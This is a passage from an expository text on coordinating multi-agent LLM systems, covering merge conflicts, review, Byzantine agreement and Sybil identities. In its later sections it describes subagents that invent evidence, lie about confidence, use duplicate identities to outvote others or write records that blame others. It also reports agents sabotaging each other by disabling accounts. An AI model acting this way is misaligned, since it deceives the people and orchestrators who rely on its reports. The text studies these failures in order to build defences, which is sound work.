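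Binding set contraction helps when the designer wants only mixed papers but each counts just 0.2 towards either subject, while a single-subject paper counts 1 towards its own. Suppose the model can't list more single-subject papers than mixed ones. It could list only mixed papers, which would score 0.2 on both subjects, but a list that is one quarter economics, one quarter computer science and half mixed scores 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 on both, so the model returns that instead. A copy asked for economics returns half economics and half mixed papers, and a copy asked for computer science does the same with computer science papers. Both lists contain as many single-subject papers as the model's limit allows (the limit is "binding"), but their overlap contains only mixed papers, so it is well within the limit.

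Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that a combination that does none of these things can't go beyond what a single copy can produce. Only feasibility expansion guarantees an improvement by itself; the other two must also meet stricter conditions. The researchers also built working examples of all three with GPT models on a small reference-list task.

So an aggregator that returns one report unchanged, such as a majority vote, can't produce an output that a single copy couldn't. It can still make a good answer more likely. The theory doesn't cover this benefit, because its copies always return their best-scoring output and never make random mistakes.

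The overlap of two lists is the same in either order. Finding it also requires no task labels, since a paper's title usually shows its subject.

### Edits to shared files

A coding agent's output is often a change to a file that other agents are also changing. Suppose A renames the variable `user` to `customer` throughout a file, and B adds a line that uses `user`. If B's edit goes in first, A's edit also renames the variable in the new line, and the program works. If A's edit goes in first, B's line refers to a variable that no longer exists, and the program fails. Writing $E_A$ and $E_B$ for the edits and $s$ for the original file,

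$$E_A(E_B(s))\neq E_B(E_A(s)).$$

The result depends on the order of the edits, not on which agent wrote them. Having agents edit separate files makes the order irrelevant but doesn't guarantee a working program. If agent B's line is in a file that agent A's edit doesn't cover, both orders give the same broken program.

The developers of Cursor, a code editor, faced this problem at a large scale. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares an old and a new version of their swarm, using figures published in July 2026. Both versions had to build the database program SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, without its source code or internet access. Planner agents split the job and worker agents wrote the code.

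When two workers changed the same part of a file, one often overwrote the other's change or gave up its own. In the new swarm, a neutral agent merges the two changes for both workers. Other measures prevent conflicts. Planners must not leave the same design decision to two groups, and they record their decisions in shared documents. If a file grows too large, workers can flag it, and the system blocks further changes until another agent has split it up.

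Lin gives detailed figures for the runs in which the model Grok 4.5 did both the planning and the work.

| | Old swarm, paused before its second hour ended | New swarm, four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

The old swarm also saved changes about 70 times as fast as the new one, with 68,000 in two hours. At its slower pace, the new swarm would have made about 1,900 changes in four hours. It therefore had at most about one conflict for every two changes, compared with about one per change for the old swarm. Much of the drop in conflicts came from making fewer changes. The new swarm was still an improvement because it got further with fewer changes, passing 80% of a hidden test suite within four hours and eventually all of it.

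The new swarm also scored higher than the old one with other models, but Cursor changed many things at once, so these comparisons can't show which measure helped most. Cursor was also testing its own product. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, SpaceX recently bought the company behind Cursor, and Lin describes Grok 4.5 as "our" model.

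The task is also unusually well suited to a swarm because SQLite has a detailed manual and a test suite with known answers. Cognition, which also sells coding agents, says earlier demonstrations, including a web browser built by Cursor's swarm, had a simple, verifiable measure of success that most real software lacks.

### Reviewers who see different material

Cursor's swarm also uses agents to review finished work. Lin's team tried giving a reviewer the worker's full record, only its output, or only the code, and also tried different models as reviewers. No single kind of review found every error, but Lin reports that reviewers that miss different kinds of errors complement each other, and suspects that they contributed a lot to the quality of the results. The post gives no measurements of this.

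Giving reviewers different material could help them catch more errors between them. If three reviewers each miss 30% of errors independently, all three miss only $0.3^3=2.7\%$. If they read the same material in the same way and miss the same errors, the figure stays at 30%. A reviewer who reads the worker's record can notice a skipped test but may also accept the worker's mistaken reasoning, which can't mislead a reviewer who sees only the code.

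If an orchestrator flags a change whenever any reviewer reports an error, adding reviewers also adds false alarms. If three independent reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of sound changes, about 14% of sound changes will draw at least one objection. To check these objections, the orchestrator needs a record of what each reviewer was shown, which is another kind of task label.

### Named agents and shared message boards

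Some swarms let agents write to each other instead of reporting only to an orchestrator. Cursor's agents maintain a shared folder of notes, and every new agent receives the folder's index. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms with a shared forum. In one test, 45 agents received the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were new and valid.

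With the model Claude Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. But the independent agents had to stay within core directories, and about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside them. Within those directories, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. They had only 12 flaws in common, so they were largely complementary.

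The 45 agents started out identical, but some built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. After that, agents could use the names on the forum to decide whom to ask about a certain kind of problem.

Names can also help identical agents divide work and avoid doing the same thing, even if the names don't indicate the quality of a report. Agents with the same model and the same information tend to make the same choice. In another test, 18 out of 30 agents building a computer game together called their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". Adding each agent's name to its branch would have kept the branches apart.

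Assigning roles made little difference in the game tests, where Anthropic told some swarms which teams to form and gave others a chief executive who handed out the work. The model the agents ran on mattered more. Agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often changed the same files and then abandoned the conflicting work. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by staying in their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of their changes.

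Communication can't reconcile tasks that contradict each other. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. They sabotaged each other's work, for example by disabling accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but some agents had to abandon their instructions. Whoever assigns the tasks has to notice the contradiction beforehand.

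Coordination also increases token use. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* says a group typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent, partly because agents need copies of the same background and have to exchange messages. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work.

Agents that hold different pieces of evidence can also choose wrongly if they vote before sharing it. Suppose four agents choose between X and Y. All of them know the same three points in favour of X, and each also knows one point in favour of Y that the others don't. If all points count equally, every agent sees three points against one and votes for X, although the full evidence favours Y by four to three. Weighting the agents by skill wouldn't change the result, because they all vote the same way.

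Anthropic tested groups of four agents on problems of this type and let them discuss the evidence before voting. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups running on other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. An orchestrator that splits up the evidence should ask its subagents for the facts they found, with sources, and let an agent that can see all of them decide.

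## Deceptive reporters and duplicate identities

An agent that bases its decision on its subagents' findings needs those findings to be true. The subagents discussed so far have mostly been wrong by accident. But a subagent may also mislead deliberately, because it is following instructions hidden in a web page or works for a company with an interest in the answer. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) measures how much damage such subagents do to a Mixture-of-Agents, a layered design from 2024.

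### Misleading reports in a Mixture-of-Agents

Their version has seven agents in three layers. Three proposers answer the user's question independently. Three more agents each read the question and all three proposals, then write an improved answer. A last model reads those three answers and writes the final one. Each later layer receives the previous layer's answers as joined text, so the design doesn't guarantee order-invariance or anonymity.

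In one test, the system answered the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0, and a judge model compared each answer with one from an earlier GPT-4 model. The win rate corrects for length, since judges tend to prefer long answers. The researchers told some agents in the middle layer to argue for the opposite conclusion and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Misleading agents in the middle layer | Win rate (%) |
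|---|---|
| None | 48.29 |
| One of three | 43.75 |
| Two of three | 38.09 |
| All three | 24.68 |

The last model, Llama 3.1 70B, wins 38.1% of the time on its own. With two misleading agents, the system therefore did no better than that model alone. A single misleading agent could do as much damage if it ran on the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, reducing the win rate from 49.2% to 37.9%.

One question was which soil suits cacti. Two middle-layer agents recommended a well-draining mix, while the third cited invented studies to claim that cacti prefer clay. The last model called the matter an ongoing debate and suggested a balance between the two. It did better on a question about how many of 12 eggs are left after someone drops two and eats five. One agent argued for 5.8, but the last model still answered five.

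Wolf and colleagues also used 500 difficult multiple-choice questions about long passages, and the last model couldn't see the passages. The truthful agents had the right answer, while the misleading ones argued against it and for a particular wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of right answers for three sizes of the last model.

| Last model | No misleading agents | One of six | Four of six | All six |
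|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 71.8 | 12.7 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.4 | 87.8 | 29.4 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 99.0 | 91.8 | 34.3 | 8.4 |

On the multiple-choice questions, larger models were less affected by a misleading agent. One such agent lowered the smallest model's score by 26 points and the largest model's by 7. With four misleading agents, even the largest model scored below the 45.9% it got without any reports. But on AlpacaEval, a misleading agent did about the same damage whatever the aggregator's size, so a larger aggregator isn't clearly more robust.

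The damage was greater when each agent saw only part of the passage. With Mixtral 8x22B as the last model, one misleading agent reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. Leaving out that agent's report, along with its part of the passage, raised accuracy by 45 points, to about 89%. Losing that information lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, so the deception caused nearly all the damage.

### Defences that discard the minority

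Wolf and colleagues borrow two of their four defences from the election of the Venetian doge, which alternated votes with random draws so that no family could control the result. Both defences run the last model on every non-empty subset of the three reports, which gives seven answers. One takes a majority vote of the seven. The other sorts them into two groups by similarity of meaning, discards the smaller group and has the model write a final answer from the rest.

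The remaining two defences sort the three reports into groups. One discards the smaller group before the last model reads anything, and the other shows the model all the reports and tells it which group each belongs to. The table shows the results for the test where one misleading agent had reduced accuracy from 92% to 44%.

| Defence | Runs of the last model | Accuracy (%) | Share of the loss recovered (%) |
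|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over all subsets | 7 | 61 | 35 |
| Discard the smaller group of subset answers | 8 | 80 | 75 |
| Tell the model the groups | 1 | 55 | 23 |
| Discard the smaller group of reports | 1 | 82 | 79 |

The filter that used the least compute was also the most accurate. Only the two defences that discard a group applied to AlpacaEval, where they raised the win rate from 37.9% to 50.1% and 50.2%. This is a full recovery, since the system scored 49.2% without deception and the standard error was about 1.5 points.

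Wolf and colleagues explain the vote over subsets with a short calculation. Three of the seven subsets contain only truthful reports, so assume that they give the right answer. The misleading report alone gives a wrong one. The other three subsets mix truthful and misleading reports, and the vote needs only one of these to come out right. If the misleading report wins in each mixed subset with probability $p$, independently, the vote is right with probability

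$$1-p^3.$$

Without a defence, the misleading answer won about half the time. At $p=0.5$ the formula gives 87.5%, but the measured accuracy was 61%. An argument that persuades a model once will probably persuade it again, so the three mixed subsets don't fail independently. The misleading report may also have more influence when there is only one truthful report against it.

All these defences assume that most reports are truthful. If two of the three reports are misleading in the same way, the filter discards the truthful one. It can also discard a truthful report for being unusual, such as the only one that describes a crash.

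### What a symmetric rule can withstand

The mean and the median are both order-invariant and anonymous, but a single false report can move the mean as far as its sender likes. If five reporters estimate how many minutes a job will take and report 10, 11, 12, 13 and 1000, the mean is 209.2 and the median is 12.

In statistics, the breakdown point of a method is the smallest share of corrupt reports that can push its result arbitrarily far. For the mean of five reports, it is one fifth. The median of five withstands two corrupt reports, because it still lies within the range of the three honest ones. For example, if three honest reports are 10, 11 and 12 and two false ones are 1000, the median is 12. If one of the honest reports is also replaced with 1000, the median becomes 1000.

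As long as fewer than half the reports are corrupt, the median stays within the range of the honest ones, but it can still move within that range. The honest reports 10, 11 and 12 have a median of 11, which the two false reports raised to 12. This shift can be large if the honest reporters disagree widely.

No rule that ignores order and identity can be reliable when half the reporters may be deceptive. Suppose three reports give 10 and three give 1000. Either group could be the honest one, and the rule receives the same multiset in both cases. To tell the cases apart, it would need other information, such as the name of a trusted reporter.

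An honest majority may not be enough for a majority vote to be right, because honest reporters also make mistakes. Suppose that four of eleven reporters always vote for the wrong answer and the other seven are each right 80% of the time, independently. The right answer needs six votes, so at least six of the seven must be right, which happens 58% of the time. If all eleven were honest and equally accurate, the vote would be right 99% of the time.

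### Agreement without a trusted collector

The median also needs someone to compute it. If the members of a group send their reports to one another instead of to an orchestrator, a faulty member can tell different members different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied this as the Byzantine generals problem in 1982. They showed that the working members can be sure of agreeing, whatever $f$ faulty members do, only if the group has

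$$n\ge 3f+1$$

members. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, state the same limit as $f<n/3$.

A group of three can't tolerate one faulty member. Suppose A tells B "yes", and C tells B that A said "no". Either A told them different things or C is lying, and B can't tell which. Adding a fourth member, D, resolves this. If C is lying, B gets "yes" from A and D, and "no" only from C. If A is faulty and sends "yes" to B and C but "no" to D, then once those three share what they heard, each has two "yes" messages and one "no", so they all choose "yes".

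The result assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it and that members notice missing messages. It also assumes that nobody can prove what a third member said. With signatures that no one can forge, B could check C's claim, and agreement is possible with any number of faulty members. An orchestrator that collects all the reports itself also avoids the problem, because each subagent gives it only one version. If the orchestrator is trustworthy, the median's limit of just under half applies instead of one third.

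The protocol ensures that working subagents reach the same conclusion, but it doesn't test whether that conclusion is right. If four working subagents all overlook the same security flaw, they will agree that the code is safe.

### Tests of fault-tolerant groups

Language models often fail to agree even when nobody is trying to stop them. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a number between 0 and 50. The agents announced and revised their numbers for up to 50 rounds, or until two thirds voted to stop. The honest agents succeeded if they all ended on the same number and one of them had started with it.

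Only 41.6% of 600 games without malicious agents succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. A program could win every game in a single round by having all the agents adopt the lowest number. Merely warning the Qwen3-14B agents that some members might be malicious reduced their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

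When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones, the groups succeeded less often. Most failed games ran out of time, and the groups seldom settled on an invalid number. The malicious agents couldn't send different messages to different members or pretend to be someone else, so the setting was easier than the one Lamport and colleagues considered.

Zheng and colleagues report much better results, in which groups stayed accurate when six of seven agents were "malicious". Each agent states an answer and a confidence score, and adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. But the "malicious" agents were only weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo in a group with GPT-4o-mini. In one mathematics test, the seven agents averaged 70% before they communicated, so the six "malicious"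 ones must have been right at least 65% of the time. Each task had only ten questions, which the researchers picked because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. These results don't contradict the one-third limit, which has to hold for every possible kind of misbehaviour.

The method is vulnerable to an agent that lies about its confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested it with seven agents, one of which gave wrong answers with a confidence of 1.0. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the accuracy of the stronger honest agents fell from 78% to 0% after they communicated in a fully connected group.

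Lee and colleagues propose an alternative in which each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores the senders' confidence. The agent discards up to $F$ of the answers that score below its own, where $F$ is the number of unreliable neighbours it should tolerate, and then revises its answer. In the same test, a majority of the honest agents was right on 76.7% of the problems after six rounds.

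They also tried both methods with four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversarial ones. On another mathematics competition, the honest majority was right 93.3% of the time with the new method and 10.0% with the old one. However, all four honest agents had been right on every problem before they communicated. A majority vote on all seven agents' first answers would have scored 100%, so discussion made the group slightly worse even with the new method.

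The method also took more computation than a vote. With $n$ agents and $T$ rounds, it needs $n(1+2T)$ model calls, so seven agents and six rounds need 91 calls, compared with seven for a vote. Its accuracy depends on how well each agent can score answers, and an agent overconfident in a wrong answer may discard the right ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also tested only one kind of adversary, in groups of seven or nine.

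In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), worker agents answer at the same time, evaluator agents independently score all the answers, and a rule that tolerates some false scores picks the winner. No agent leads the group, so a series of malicious leaders can't force it to start again.

### One party with many names

Every guarantee above depends on counting reporters. Suppose four honest reporters say 10, 11, 12 and 13, and one dishonest party registers under five names and reports 1000 under each. The median of the nine reports is 1000. Ten members can tolerate three faults under the Byzantine limit, but a dishonest party that controls four of them exceeds that limit.

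Douceur described this kind of attack on computer networks in 2002 and called it a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the concept to AI agents and warns that duplicate identities can distort any process that uses the number of agents as a signal. A party that can create unlimited names can outvote an honest group of any size. An anonymous rule has no protection against this, because its result depends on how many reports there are but not on who sent them.

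Honest copies of one model cause a similar problem without any attack, because their errors are correlated. An aggregator that receives only the reports can't determine whether ten matching answers come from ten independent sources, ten copies of one model or one deceptive reporter using ten identities.

One defence is to give new identities little influence. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, each new identity starts with a minimum weight and gains more only after its contributions pass review. The extra influence from $m$ duplicates is at most proportional to $m$ times that weight. With a minimum weight of 0.01, a thousand duplicates would still have as much influence as ten full members. The paper notes that a program can create thousands of agents at almost no cost, so the protocol also needs other measures, such as limits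 on how fast new identities can join.

Another defence is to make identities harder to obtain. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to a verified legal entity. But *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists as a threat a swarm of agents that each have a valid identity. Checking each identity on its own would not expose such a swarm, so the system also has to record which agents belong to the same owner.

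### Verified senders and unlabelled reports

An orchestrator can verify who sent each report but hide the names from the aggregating model, so that they don't bias it as they did in the debates. Polling stations similarly check each voter's name against the register but leave it off the ballot.

A program can give each subagent a secret key when it starts and accept only one report per key. It logs the sender, the model version, the owner and everything the subagent received. It then limits the number of votes from each source, removes the names, shuffles the reports and passes them to the aggregating model. If the model's output lists report 3 as decisive, the program can look up which subagent wrote it.

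Suppose one company sends eleven reports that say "no" and ten other companies each send one that says "yes". The result is "no" by eleven to ten if each report gets one vote, but "yes" by ten to one if each company gets one vote.

It is hard to decide what counts as one source. A limit per owner doesn't help if ten owners use the same model and share its flaws, and a limit per model doesn't help if one owner gives ten different models the same dishonest instructions. The program should therefore record both owner and model, and may need to limit both. Either limit can also discard good evidence. If one company's ten agents each tested a different part of some software, counting their ten findings as one would lose nine.

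Verification has drawbacks. An orchestrator can easily issue keys to subagents it starts itself, but checking the legal identity of outside agents takes time and excludes people who can't or don't want to prove who they are. Detailed logs may contain confidential data, and whoever controls them can alter them. A verified agent can also lie or come under someone else's control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes attackers who compromise existing agents instead of inventing new ones, which a register of names would not reveal.

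### Tracing a failure to one agent

Logs are most useful after something goes wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collects 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, looking for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned each failure into a success. They were unsure about 15–30% of their judgments. The best automated method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time.

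Those logs contained the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that at least 21% of the failures can't be reliably traced from such logs. They collected 220 new failures from three systems and also recorded the agents' inputs and settings. An agent that could search these full logs identified the right component 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time, compared with about 54% and 17% with outputs alone. Rerunning the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

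These results assume that the investigator knows the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, accuracy with full logs fell to 59.1% for identifying the component and 26.1% for identifying the step. *DCFA* (2026) notes that existing methods still do worse on long records. The failures in both collections were also ordinary mistakes. An agent that intends to deceive may write a record that points to another agent, so these figures probably overstate how well the methods would identify a deceptive agent.

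Tracing a bad answer to its source should be easier when subagents report independently, because the orchestrator can rerun the aggregator leaving out one report at a time. In the cactus example, removing the report that recommended clay would show whether it caused the bad advice. This test fails if two reports contain the same falsehood, since removing either one leaves the other. In that case, the orchestrator can use its logs to find reports with the same owner or model and remove them together.

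Even with full logs, the automated method blamed the wrong component in about a third of cases. An orchestrator that excluded every subagent the method blamed would often exclude an honest one. It should first repeat the task without the blamed subagent and check whether the failure disappears.
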